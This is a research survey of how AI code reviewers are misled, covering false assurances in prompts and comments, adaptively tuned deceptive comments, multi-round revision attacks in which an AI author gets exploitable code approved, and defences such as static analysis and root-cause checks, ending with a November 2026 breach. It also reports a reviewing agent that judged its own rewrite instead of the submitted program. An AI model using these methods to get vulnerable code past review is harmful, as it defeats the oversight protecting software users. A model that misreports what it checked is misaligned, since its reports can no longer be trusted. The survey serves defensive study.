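A reviewer that can run code may still misjudge it. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs. It accepted none of the buggy ones but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version, not the program it was supposed to judge.

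### How a strict reviewer can still be swayed

These findings are compatible because a strict reviewer can still change its verdict for bad reasons. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 38% of the correct Java programs, yet it accepted more than twice as many wrong ones when a comment claimed the code was correct.

How strict a model looks also depends on the kind of bugs it reviews. GPT-4o accepted between 37% and 43% of the wrong programs in the four languages reported in Moon and colleagues' main results. In Jin and Chen's experiment, it accepted at most 11% of the buggy programs when it gave only a verdict. The two studies used different prompts, but they also used different kinds of programs. Moon and colleagues used real contest entries that had failed, whereas many of Jin and Chen's bugs were planted. A reviewer that catches nearly every planted bug may do much worse on mistakes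 people make themselves.

Neither Farrag nor Mahmud added misleading comments or labels, so the low rates of missed bugs they found don't show that current models resist such cues. The best recent evidence on that comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models that could run code and inspect files while judging whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

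The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In the two Claude models, most of these reversals came after the model had investigated and stated the right conclusion in its own words. It then deferred to the expert anyway, which better tools wouldn't fix.

On four of the five sets of tasks, the models were easier to talk into condemning good work than into approving bad work. The reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of fixes to real software projects and is the closest of the five to code review. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made good work harder to condemn there, and that this popular benchmark may have been in the models' training data.

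The note had one of its strongest effects when it was in the reviewer's instructions, which an outside contributor usually can't write. When Brown and colleagues placed it in the middle of the record of the agent's work, it had about half as much effect. That placement is closer to what a contributor controls in a pull request, though the match isn't exact.

### From correctness to malice

In all these experiments, models judged whether code worked or which answer was better, so the percentages don't measure how often a reviewer would approve malicious code. Safety training may also help models notice signs of theft even when they misjudge an algorithm.

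The basic weakness probably carries over to judging malice, since a model that changes its verdict on identical behaviour isn't judging behaviour alone. It could be worse for malice, because labels had the most influence on hard problems and intent is often hard to judge from a few changed lines.

GPT-4o's response to misleading descriptions is harder to interpret. It may have rejected the program because the comments didn't match the code, which would be useful when reviewing malicious code. Or it may have relied on the comments and rejected the program for doing the wrong task. In that case, it might also rely on a harmless description of a harmful program. Moon and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is correct.

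Strictness about correctness offers little protection, since the author of malicious code can satisfy each complaint, even an imaginary one, and resubmit.

Resubmitting code unchanged can sometimes work. Farrag had second verdicts for 167 cases in which a model had rejected a program labelled correct, and 28 of those verdicts were acceptances. Mahmud saw less variation, and three models gave the same verdict five times in a row on 93% to 94% of designs. An attacker would therefore gain something by asking again, but much less than if each review were independent.

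None of the studies tested code that had actually been improved. Random names and unused functions make code worse, and Zhao and colleagues only labelled code as refined. It is still unknown whether real error handling and input checks would make a reviewer more lenient towards the same harmful behaviour.

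## How assurances about security affect a reviewer

Researchers have also tested how models look for security flaws in code after reading an assurance that it has none. They used vulnerable rather than malicious code, and kept it the same while varying the assurances.

### Telling a model that code is safe

For *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 250 pairs of files from open-source projects. One file in each pair had a known vulnerability and the other had the developers' fix. Three vulnerable files were empty, which left 247. The typical file had 707 lines and the typical fix changed five, so the two versions looked almost the same. The vulnerabilities were either injection flaws, where a website treats a visitor's input as code, or memory errors in C programs.

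Six models judged every file under five prompts. All the prompts asked for a verdict, a line number and an explanation, but they framed the file differently:

- **Neutral:** no hint about security.
- **Weak "bug present":** the file may contain vulnerabilities.
- **Strong "bug present":** the file contains a particular type of vulnerability.
- **Weak "bug free":** the file is probably secure.
- **Strong "bug free":** the file doesn't contain a particular type of vulnerability.

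Framing code as bug-free lowered the detection rate by between 6.9 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.5) and 93.5 points (GPT-4o-mini). GPT-4o-mini therefore flagged at most 6.5% of the vulnerable files after the assurance.

Bug-present framing had much less effect. With the neutral prompt, the models already raised false alarms on 68% to 97% of the fixed files, and warnings barely changed these rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate, raised fewer false alarms after the weak warning and more after the strong one.

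Mitropoulos and colleagues call the effect strongly asymmetric because assurances caused many missed flaws while warnings caused few extra false alarms. But a model that already flags nine in ten fixed files can't raise many more false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings have no effect on models.

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged at least 93.5% of the vulnerable files and at least 88% of the fixed ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Its detection rate probably collapsed under the assurance more because its default answer changed from yes to no than because it became worse at finding flaws.

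A reviewer can also flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Of Opus 4.5's alerts on vulnerable files, only 54.0% described the right flaw with the neutral prompt, compared with 61.5% with the strong bug-free prompt. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that Opus found about as many of the real flaws with the assurance as without it, and that the alerts it stopped raising were mostly ones that had misidentified the flaw.

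Some of the alerts counted as false alarms were correct. Mitropoulos and colleagues checked 240 alerts on fixed files and found that 25% pointed to other real bugs, which the projects' developers later fixed. The share was 57.5% for Opus. The remaining alerts were mistakes, most often because the model missed a safety check in the file or misread what the code did.

The first version of the paper covered only the four older models, whose detection rates fell by 16 to 93 points. Injection flaws were easier to hide with assurances than memory errors were. All four models missed 34 flaws under the strong assurance, and most of these flaws came from leaving out protections that a reader could take for unnecessary overhead.

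The assurances in this experiment were part of the reviewer's prompt, which a contributor usually can't edit. Brown and colleagues' false expert note had less effect when it was placed outside the reviewer's instructions, so these results probably overstate what a contributor could achieve with the same words.

### Comments that hardly changed the verdict

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested assurances in comments, which a contributor controls. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each with identical executable code. One version had no comments. The others had accurate, neutral, subtly wrong or openly reassuring comments, or used one of three more elaborate kinds of deception.

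Eight models then looked for vulnerabilities. The main comparison was between no comments and openly reassuring ones:

| Model | Detection without comments | Detection with false assurances | Flaws newly missed | Flaws newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
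| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and three models did slightly better with the false assurances. With 100 programs, Thornton could have detected a ten-point drop in the commercial models but might have missed a drop of three or four points.

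Thornton traced most of the apparent improvement in detection with elaborate comments to the choice of programs. Only the first 30 programs had versions with these comments. None of the 30 was in Java, the hardest language for the models, and the commercial models already caught 98% of the flaws in these programs without any comments.

Thornton argues that some flaws are a bigger problem than deceptive comments because models miss them with or without such comments. Four of the five commercial models missed that a login check's running time gave away secret information. Three missed a race condition, where something changes between a program's permission check and the action it permits. Three also missed the flaw in a Java program whose access rules were each correct but left a gap when combined. To find such flaws, a model has to work out how the program behaves over time or how its parts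 interact.

### What Thornton's defences achieved

Thornton tested four defences on four of the commercial models. Detection with the reassuring comments was about 92.5% before any defence.

| Defence | Detection | Previously missed cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model results from static analysis to verify | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Review twice, with and without comments, and combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
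| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |

Static analysis performed best and required only a single review. The test was easy for this method, though, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could find every flaw in the set. The scoring may also have helped. A model got credit if its answer contained a keyword for the right vulnerability, and the static analysis results could supply that keyword.

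The detection rates probably overstate how well all four defences work, so the last column is a better guide. Warnings about suspicious comments appeared to raise detection by more than two points but recovered none of the missed cases, probably because the defence tests included the elaborate comments and so gave extra weight to the 30 easier programs.

The case against removing comments as a defence is weak. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them, but that drop wasn't statistically significant, and 89% was also the model's rate on the original programs without comments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better with comments removed than at baseline.

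Telling the models to distrust comments also helped. The reassuring comments caused 14 new misses across the commercial models with the ordinary prompt, four with this instruction, and ten with a prompt that made the models trace data through the program in fixed steps. Thornton didn't measure false alarms for any of these defences, but reviewing twice and keeping every finding would probably increase them.

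### Why the studies disagree

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, report that misleading comments adapted to a detector's feedback hid 91% to 100% of the flaws that four AI vulnerability detectors had previously caught. That looks incompatible with Thornton's result, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Mitropoulos and colleagues' framing test | Thornton | Wu and Nita-Rotaru |
|---|---|---|---|
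| Models | Four older models and two Claude 4.5 models | Eight, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 | Two small specialised models, and systems using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| Assurance | In the prompt | In comments | In comments |
| Adapted to the reviewer's answers | No | No | Yes |
| Code | Real files, often long | Programs of about 15 to 60 lines | C and C++ functions based on real projects |
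| Reviewer could run the code | No | No | No |

Adaptation explains most of the gap. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru used one fixed comment on the same four detectors, it hid only 2.6% to 17.3% of the flaws.

The studies also measured success differently. Thornton subtracted the newly caught flaws from the newly missed ones, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted only verdicts that changed from vulnerable to safe. By the second method, Thornton's comments hid 12 of the 72 flaws that Llama had caught, or 17%. The same method gives 14% and 23% for the other two open models and between 1% and 7% for the commercial models. The two studies' results for fixed comments are therefore roughly similar.

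Llama also caught 11 flaws that it had missed without comments, so many of these changes may be random. Random changes matter more in an adaptive test, which allows dozens of attempts per flaw and requires only one to succeed. Some of the successes that Wu and Nita-Rotaru report could therefore be chance reversals. Chance can't explain them all, because one detector that had let through 91% of the flaws let through none once it received a separate analysis of the code without comments.

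The type of flaw probably mattered too, though nobody has tested this separately. Thornton's programs were short and self-contained, so a model could see that an assurance was false. Wu and Nita-Rotaru used null-pointer flaws, where a program uses a memory address that may be empty. Whether the address can be empty often depends on code elsewhere in the project, so a detector that can't see that code has trouble disproving a claim about the address.

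The choice of models is a less convincing explanation. Bug-free framing affected Claude Opus 4.5 far less than GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that stronger models resist it better. But Thornton's weakest model, which caught only 53% of the flaws, showed no overall drop in detection from false assurances.

None of the three experiments let the reviewer run code, so running code can't explain why their results conflict. Reviewers could run code in a later test by Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, and methods that changed only text or comments succeeded in 1.3% to 8.2% of cases. Running code may help explain these low rates, but those reviewers also used newer models, so its separate effect is unknown.

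The reviewer's instructions may also matter. Thornton asked the models to look for vulnerabilities, whereas Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, asked eight review agents to approve or reject pull requests, without mentioning security. They kept each code change fixed, varied its description, and found that misleading descriptions could influence the agents, with a large gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

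Melo and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by keeping only pull requests that at least one of two small models had already approved, so their approval rates would overstate the risk from an average vulnerable change. Those two models were also among the eight tested, which makes the two models' results look especially bad.

### Hiding the description and comments

One defence against misleading assurances is to use software to remove the pull request's description, the comments and the commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a set of changes) before the model sees the code.

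Mitropoulos and colleagues tried this on changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities into real projects. They used two review tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and CodeRabbit, and compared approvals with different parts of the misleading text hidden:

| Text hidden from the reviewer | Claude Code approvals, out of 17 | CodeRabbit approvals, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
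| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

When the researchers hid only the description, CodeRabbit still approved most of the vulnerable changes, because the comments or the commit message could mislead it just as well. When the comments and commit message were hidden too, the tools approved only changes that they had also approved with a neutral description. CodeRabbit still approved three because of a bug in its review process, and it rejected them when the researchers simulated a fix for the bug.

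Hiding the text therefore removed its influence, but it can't help with flaws that a reviewer misses even when it sees only the code, such as the race condition in Thornton's test. Every change in this test was vulnerable, so the results don't show how many honest changes the tools would reject without a description.

There is reason to expect assurances about security to have some effect on a reviewer. *LAURA* (2025) describes a system that gives the model a pull request's title and description along with the code, because they explain the purpose, scope and reasons for a change. For example, a developer might remove a login check because the company has decided to make a page public. Without the description, the change looks like a security flaw.

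A false description can also expose an attacker. In another test, Mitropoulos and colleagues added stock assurances, such as claims of expertise, to the same vulnerable changes. Across 264 combinations, the assurances helped only once, and none of five repeat reviews reproduced that approval. Sometimes they backfired, as when Claude Code approved a change with a neutral description but rejected it with a misleading one after noticing that the code did the opposite of what was described. Hiding the description from a reviewer would prevent it from noticing such contradictions.

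A compromise is to have the model judge the code without its comments first, then show it the comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that this reduced the success rate of adaptive comments to zero on one detector and about 50% on two others, but left it at 96% on the fourth. In that detector, several agents debate the verdict, and the later agents could still abandon the original finding.

Filtering the comments worked better. A separate model removed comments that it couldn't verify from the visible code, and fewer than 3% of the misleading ones got past it. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't adapt the comments to the filter, and adaptation had made the biggest difference in the rest of their study.

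Just telling the model not to trust comments did little against adaptive comments. Their success rate stayed above 90% on three of the four detectors and fell to 42% on the other. Thornton's sceptical prompt had a much larger effect, but it was tested only against fixed comments.

More elaborate prompts may do better. In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) gave six inexpensive models pairs of software decisions that differed only in an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that an option was popular. The cue changed the models' choices in 12.9% of pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16.1%. Asking the models to state the relevant engineering practices first, and warning them about bias, cut it to 6.3%.

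A code reviewer could similarly list a change's security requirements before reading the author's case for it. Sovrano and colleagues didn't test code review, so it is uncertain how well this would work. Their method also helped less with framing, where rewording the same facts still changed about 15% of choices. It didn't help when the prompt revealed how an earlier decision had turned out.

These defences all target misleading text, but the comments in improved malicious code may be true. A model that adds error handling and input checks will often add comments explaining them, and a filter for unverifiable claims would leave accurate comments in place. Removing every comment would still leave the added checks. The closest evidence comes from Thornton's neutral comments, which described what the code did without mentioning security. With these comments, the commercial models caught 91%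 to 95% of the flaws, about the same as with no comments.

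## An October 2026 test of AI reviewers over several rounds

The experiments on misleading text mostly kept the vulnerable code fixed and changed the words around it. In real reviews, code authors also change the code, because reviewers ask them to. The October 2026 study by Gong and colleagues is the closest published test of this back-and-forth. They found that an author who answers a reviewer's comments can get approval while a vulnerability remains in the code.

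The test used vulnerable code, not malicious code, so it covers repeated revision and review, but not improving a program written to do harm.

### How the test worked

Gong and colleagues collected 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 open-source projects. These covered 84 types of weakness and eight programming languages, though almost half came from projects built on Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Each test began with a pull request that put an already fixed vulnerability back into the project, under a neutral title and description. One AI agent acted as the author and another as the reviewer. After a rejection, the author could revise the code and resubmit it, for up to five reviews in total.

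Every case came with an exploit, a small program that triggers the vulnerability. The exploit had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the version with the developers' fix. A third agent ran it before each review and again on the approved code, adapting it if a revision had blocked the original route. An attempt counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the code and the exploit still worked on it, because an author who makes the requested changes may really fix the vulnerability. A researcher also judged 66 code samples without knowing which were which, could not decide on two, and agreed with the exploit tests on 61 of the other 64.

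The reviewer started each round in a fresh session, where it could read and run the code and read the public review history. Its instructions were to check correctness, quality, performance and security, to inspect every changed part, and to confirm that earlier problems were gone.

Some of the rules favoured the author. The author had the exploit and could test its own revisions. If a revision accidentally fixed the vulnerability, the author tried again without using up a round. Refusals didn't count either, since the researchers started a new session with the same prompt. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the author throughout, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 usually refused the role. The results show what a persistent person could achieve with a model that accepts the role, which may be much more than an ordinary user would manage.

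### What each round added

With Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, 33 of the 159 attempts succeeded (20.8%), compared with 25 (15.7%) with GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap (15.2% to 27.7% and 10.9% to 22.2%), so GPT-5.5 may not be the better reviewer. Methods that changed only the description or the comments succeeded much less often with either reviewer.

The Sonnet 5 figure rose to 70 cases (44.0%) when the author could also rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer. This is closer to real life, where a contributor controls the code, the description and the replies. Success reached 41 cases with description edits alone and 36 with replies alone, and neither increase was statistically significant. It is odd that two small gains combined into such a large one, and Gong and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the 44% result needs to be replicated.

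The gains from code changes alone came mostly in the first two rounds. The last column here assumes that every rejected case went on to the next round:

| Round | New successes | Total so far | Success rate among remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 (6.3%) | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 22 (13.8%) | 8.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 26 (16.4%) | 2.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 (18.9%) | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 33 (20.8%) | 2.3% |

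If every case had an independent 6.3% chance of success in each round, the total after five rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)⁵ ≈ 28%

That would be about 44 cases, 11 more than the test found. The formula overshoots because some vulnerabilities are easier for a reviewer to miss than others, and those tend to get through early. The ones left are mostly those the reviewer is good at catching, so another round helps the author less than the first one did.

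*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) explains the effect with an example. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. One attempt completes 50% of them. If every task had a 50% chance, a second attempt would bring the total to 75%. In the mixed set it brings the total to only 59%, because nine in ten of the tasks that failed the first time are those with a 10% chance.

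The effect can be large. In one set of real results that Huang analysed, a coding agent solved 59.7% of its tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. If every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 97%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which average success over many problems grows much more slowly than success on any single problem.

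A mixture of easy and hard cases can also reproduce the review results. Suppose the reviewer has a 21% chance per round of approving the code in 30% of the cases, and no chance of approving it in the rest. The success rate would then be 6.3% after one round and 20.8% after five, as in the test. Other mixtures would fit too, and Huang's model leaves out feedback, which the author in this test received.

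The table shows little evidence that the reviewer became more lenient over the rounds. The success rate among the remaining cases rose slightly in the second round, then fell to between 2% and 3%. In Huang's model that rate can never rise, so the increase may reflect the author's first opportunity to act on comments. With so few cases, it could also be chance. The reviewer might still have become more lenient, with the effect hidden as the easy cases dropped out.

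### What a limit on resubmissions would do

Because most successes came early, a limit on resubmissions would have to be very tight to prevent most of them. Stopping after three reviews would have prevented only seven of the 33 successes, stopping after two would have prevented 11, and stopping after one would have prevented 23. No limit could have prevented the other ten, because the reviewer approved those pull requests on the first review.

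A tight limit on review rounds would be hard on honest authors, and a project that allowed only one review would turn away a great deal of good work. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,269 review tasks from GitHub projects in which authors had revised their code after comments. The average was 3.8 rounds. They deliberately chose pull requests with several rounds, so the average for pull requests in general is lower, but they also cite evidence that nearly half of code changes on Gerrit, another review platform, go through more than one round.

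It would make more sense to send a pull request to a person after its second or third rejection. Nobody has tested whether that works, and a tired maintainer may be no stricter than the model.

Since June 2026, maintainers of a GitHub project have been able to cap how many pull requests a contributor without write access may have open at once (GitHub, 2026). The cap is meant to reduce the volume of low-quality contributions. It doesn't restrict how often someone revises a single pull request, and a contributor who closes one can open another.

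### Why a resolved comment is weak evidence of safety

Gong and colleagues think the reviewer confuses fixing the problem that a comment describes with making the code safe. After the code's author fixes the reported problem, the reviewer confirms that it is gone, takes the improvement as evidence that the code is now safe, and overlooks what remains.

This explanation fits the cases they examined closely, but it can account for at most 23 of the 33 successes, because the other ten had no earlier comments to resolve. They don't report a direct test, which would show the same final code to one reviewer that had seen the earlier rounds and another that hadn't. So in some of the later approvals, the reviewer might have missed the flaw even without seeing the earlier rounds, once the more obvious problem was gone.

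There is some independent support from ordinary reviews, where nobody was trying to deceive the model. Zheng and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the code and discussion from each round, and had four programmers sort the errors by cause. Among the defects that the models missed:

- 25.1% were unresolved problems from earlier rounds that the model had stopped mentioning.
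- 15.2% were partial fixes that the model took to be complete.
- 6.5% came from trusting the developer's claims without checking the code.

Most of the other misses happened because the models failed to connect distant parts of the code or didn't understand what the code was supposed to do, not because of the history.

The models also made the opposite mistake. 32.5% of their false alarms were about problems the author had already fixed. So they don't simply trust every fix, and their broader difficulty seems to be keeping track of what is still wrong.

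Most of the models did worse in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score, which combines the share of defects it found with the share of its reports that were correct, fell from 0.65 in round two to 0.53 in round five. GPT-5.2 fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, and one model improved slightly. Part of the decline may come from the pull requests, since difficult changes probably take more rounds.

Commercial reviewers have features that could make this worse. CodeRabbit's ordinary command for another review covers only what has changed since the last one and takes earlier comments into account. A separate command starts from scratch and ignores those comments. Anthropic's Code Review can run after every update and close a comment thread once the author has fixed the flagged problem. For teams tired of repeated small complaints, its documentation suggests a rule to report only important problems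 after the first review.

These are reasonable ways to save time and spare honest authors, but a closed thread only means that one named problem is gone. The reviewer in the October test was told to inspect every changed part in every round. A reviewer that looks only at the newest changes might do worse, but the two approaches have not yet been compared.

### What explanations do for honest and dishonest authors

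A rejection can include more or less information. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with Sonnet 5 while giving the author less of it:

| What the author received | Successes out of 159 |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 (11.9%) |
| Verdict and location of the problem | 25 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 (20.8%) |

The difference between the first row and the last was statistically significant, but neither step between them was significant by itself. Full feedback succeeded in 14 cases where a bare verdict failed, and the reverse never happened.

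That clean record is a little surprising, because individual results varied a lot elsewhere in the study. The verdict-only test also used 113 million tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 826 million with full feedback. With such a large gap, the conditions may have differed in more than the information the author received. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain than the statistics suggest.

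Explanations help honest authors as well. Gong and colleagues cite SWE-Review, a July 2026 study in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents solved the problem 8% of the time when given only a verdict and 21% of the time when given an explanation.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that one in every 1,000 rejected pull requests is hostile, a figure made up for illustration. For every 1,000 rejections, withholding explanations from everyone would prevent about 0.09 successful attacks but also about 130 successful repairs. This would be worthwhile only if preventing one attack mattered more than making a thousand repairs, which could be true for software that runs a bank but not for most projects. The calculation leaves out the honest author's other options, such as asking a colleague what went wrong.

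Gong and colleagues recommend withholding feedback more selectively, by giving full feedback on ordinary problems but leaving out the location and explanation once a security problem appears. This limits how much useful feedback is lost, but it withholds help exactly where an honest mistake is most dangerous, and they didn't test it. The author still succeeded 19 times when given only verdicts, so reducing feedback can't be the main defence. A project could instead send the full explanation to a maintainer, who would decide what to pass on.

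### How the defences did

Gong and colleagues then reran the five-round test on the 33 cases that the Sonnet 5 reviewer had missed, with five defences. One replaced Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model, and kept the instructions the same. The other four kept Sonnet 5 and changed what it had to do.

| Defence | Caught after round one | Caught after round five | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|
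| Stronger model | 26 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis of the changed files | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Full recheck of all changes every round | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the root cause is gone | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Run a supplied exploit before approving | 30 | 29 | $73 |

The original review cost $12 for these cases. The root-cause check added about $1.20 per case, a small price for software that many people rely on. For comparison, Anthropic says an average review with its commercial tool costs $15 to $25, although that tool uses several agents and the pull requests may be much larger.

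Paying for a better model was the least effective choice and the most expensive. Fable 5.1 did well in the first round but lost eight more cases by the third. With static analysis, the reviewer lost only two after the first round, possibly because it couldn't approve code while a confirmed warning from the tool remained, even if its comments had been answered.

Some of these catches may be luck. The 33 cases were selected because the original reviewer had failed on them once, and Gong and colleagues didn't run that reviewer on them again. Models don't always give the same verdict twice, so the same reviewer would probably have caught some on a second run.

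The tests with extra permissions give only a rough baseline for how many of the original 33 successes would not recur in a plain second run, since the author's behaviour also changed. The reviewer was the same and the author had more freedom, yet between nine and 16 of the successes didn't recur. If a plain second run did as well, the stronger model's 18 catches would be hardly any improvement. The root-cause check's 23 would still look better, though by less than it does in the table.

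Other studies also find a lot of variation between runs. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), five reviews of the same code changes by one model had only 27 correctly identified problems in common, and merging several reviews improved the results. A second review by the same model is therefore itself a defence, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it.

The defences were also tested on only the 33 cases that the original reviewer had missed. They might have failed on some of the 126 that it handled correctly, so the results don't show that the root-cause check would cut the total number of missed cases from 33 to ten. None of the defences was tested against the author who could also edit the description and reply to comments, and who succeeded 44% of the time.

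Running a supplied exploit worked best, but it requires someone to know about the vulnerability beforehand. Gong and colleagues present this method as an ideal for comparison. It could still be useful for old vulnerabilities, because a project can keep the exploit for each flaw it fixes and run it on every later change.

Even that test missed four cases. In some, the vulnerability could still be reached in a way the exploit didn't cover. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared two AI systems that repair vulnerabilities and found a similar limit. Exploits and ordinary tests couldn't distinguish between the two systems, but security experts who didn't know which system had written which repair preferred one system's work in 68 cases and the other's in 39, and judged 37 equal. The preferred system more often fixed the underlying cause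 instead of only stopping the known exploit.

Combining defences looks promising. Between them, the five defences caught all 33 cases, and the four that need no supplied exploit caught 30. But running all four would cost $251, about 21 times as much as the original review, and some of the benefit would come simply from reviewing the code four more times.

### Whether the defences reject good code

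A defence that rejected everything would catch every attack, so Gong and colleagues also showed the reviewers the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities. The original reviewer and the five defended ones approved the fix in all 198 reviews.

That is encouraging, but the 198 reviews covered only 33 different fixes, so they are weaker evidence than reviews of 198 different fixes would be. For any one defence, no mistakes in 33 reviews is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The fixes were also finished work by developers who knew the vulnerability, and the models may have seen some of them in training. A half-finished feature from a new contributor would be a harder test.

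Another security reviewer did reject some genuine fixes. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called PRGuard, which first proposes a specific vulnerability and then looks for evidence of it in the project's code. It wrongly blocked five of 50 real fixes with GPT-5.5 and four with the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro. When the researchers ran it twice on 44 vulnerable pull requests, up to a quarter of its verdicts changed.

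### Rejections for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also reject vulnerable code without noticing the vulnerability. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests that introduced a vulnerability or left one open. CodeRabbit blocked 24, naming the real flaw in 16 and objecting to something else in the other eight.

Rejecting malicious code for the wrong reason may do no harm in a single review, because the code still stays out. It matters much more over several rounds, because the code's author fixes the problem the reviewer named and the reviewer then has no objections left. An honest author could do this without learning that the vulnerability exists.

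CodeRabbit had the most trouble when the flaw was something missing, such as a check that the user owns the record they request. It blocked nine of 14 such pull requests and named the real flaw in three. It named none of the seven flaws where the evidence was outside the files the author changed, compared with 16 of the other 24. When a safeguard is missing, there is no bad line to point to, so the reviewer has to know from the rest of the project that the safeguard belongs there.

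Access to the whole project didn't solve this. In a small extra test, an OpenAI Codex agent could search the code without restriction. For three pull requests whose evidence was in related but unconnected files, it returned a blocking verdict in four of six reviews but never named the real flaw. CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, also named none of the flaws in the 21 cases that its rules covered.

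It is hard to say how common wrong-reason rejections are, because the rate differed widely between two groups of pull requests. Twelve of the 31 were in the test because PRGuard had discovered their vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit blocked ten of those 12 and named the real flaw in four, so 60% of its rejections were for the wrong reason. It blocked 14 of the other 19 and named the flaw in 12, so 14% of those rejections were for the wrong reason.

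The same split weakens the case for PRGuard. Using DeepSeek, it made 19 rejections that named the right flaw and supported it with evidence, while CodeRabbit made 16. But ten of PRGuard's 19 involved vulnerabilities that it had previously discovered using a different model. On the remaining pull requests, CodeRabbit made 12 such rejections and PRGuard made nine.

These results also affect how to read the October test, because Gong and colleagues counted a case as caught whenever the reviewer withheld approval from exploitable code, whatever its reason. Some security-focused reviewers checked for the wrong kind of harm and approved the code, and others may have rejected code for equally mistaken reasons. Such a rejection would count as a catch, even though the reviewer might have approved the code in a sixth round.

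## The Todoist breach of November 2026

The October test used old vulnerabilities that researchers had put back into projects. A few weeks later, an AI reviewer at the company behind Todoist received code from a real intruder who wanted to steal credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let people and programs log in). The company's chief executive said the reviewer treated this code as ordinary work.

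### What the intruder did

SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026) quotes at length from the incident report that Todoist first published on 24 November. The intruder began with a stolen credential for the version control system, which stores the company's code. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs*, gives the times:

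| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November, 14:04 | The intruder starts using the stolen credential | 0 |
| 23 November, 06:06 | The intruder obtains an administrator's credential for the employee login system | 16 |
| 08:20 to 08:22 | New accounts appear, which would keep the intruder's access open | 18 |
| 09:08 | The intruder can query databases and run commands on the live servers | 19 |
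| 12:45 to 12:51 | The intruder downloads a file of user records | 23 |
| 17:01 | Monitoring software notices an unexpected administrator account | 27 |

Code review is relevant to the first 16 hours of the breach, when the intruder changed workflows in three of Todoist's code repositories. A workflow is a series of steps that runs automatically, for example to test or release a program, and it often needs credentials. The altered workflows collected credentials for the intruder, who then took over an employee's account and used it to reach the company's cloud servers.

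Todoist found no changes to the app's own code. The malicious code therefore stole credentials, and the intruder took the users' data hours later by other means.

The downloaded file covered about 6% of users and held email addresses, account creation dates and password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords. The hashes were made with SHA-1, an old method that makes passwords too easy to guess. Todoist had adopted newer methods but kept these hashes so that people who hadn't changed their passwords in over ten years could still log in. The company says it should have dropped SHA-1 sooner. Todoist found no sign that the intruder had logged in to the affected accounts.

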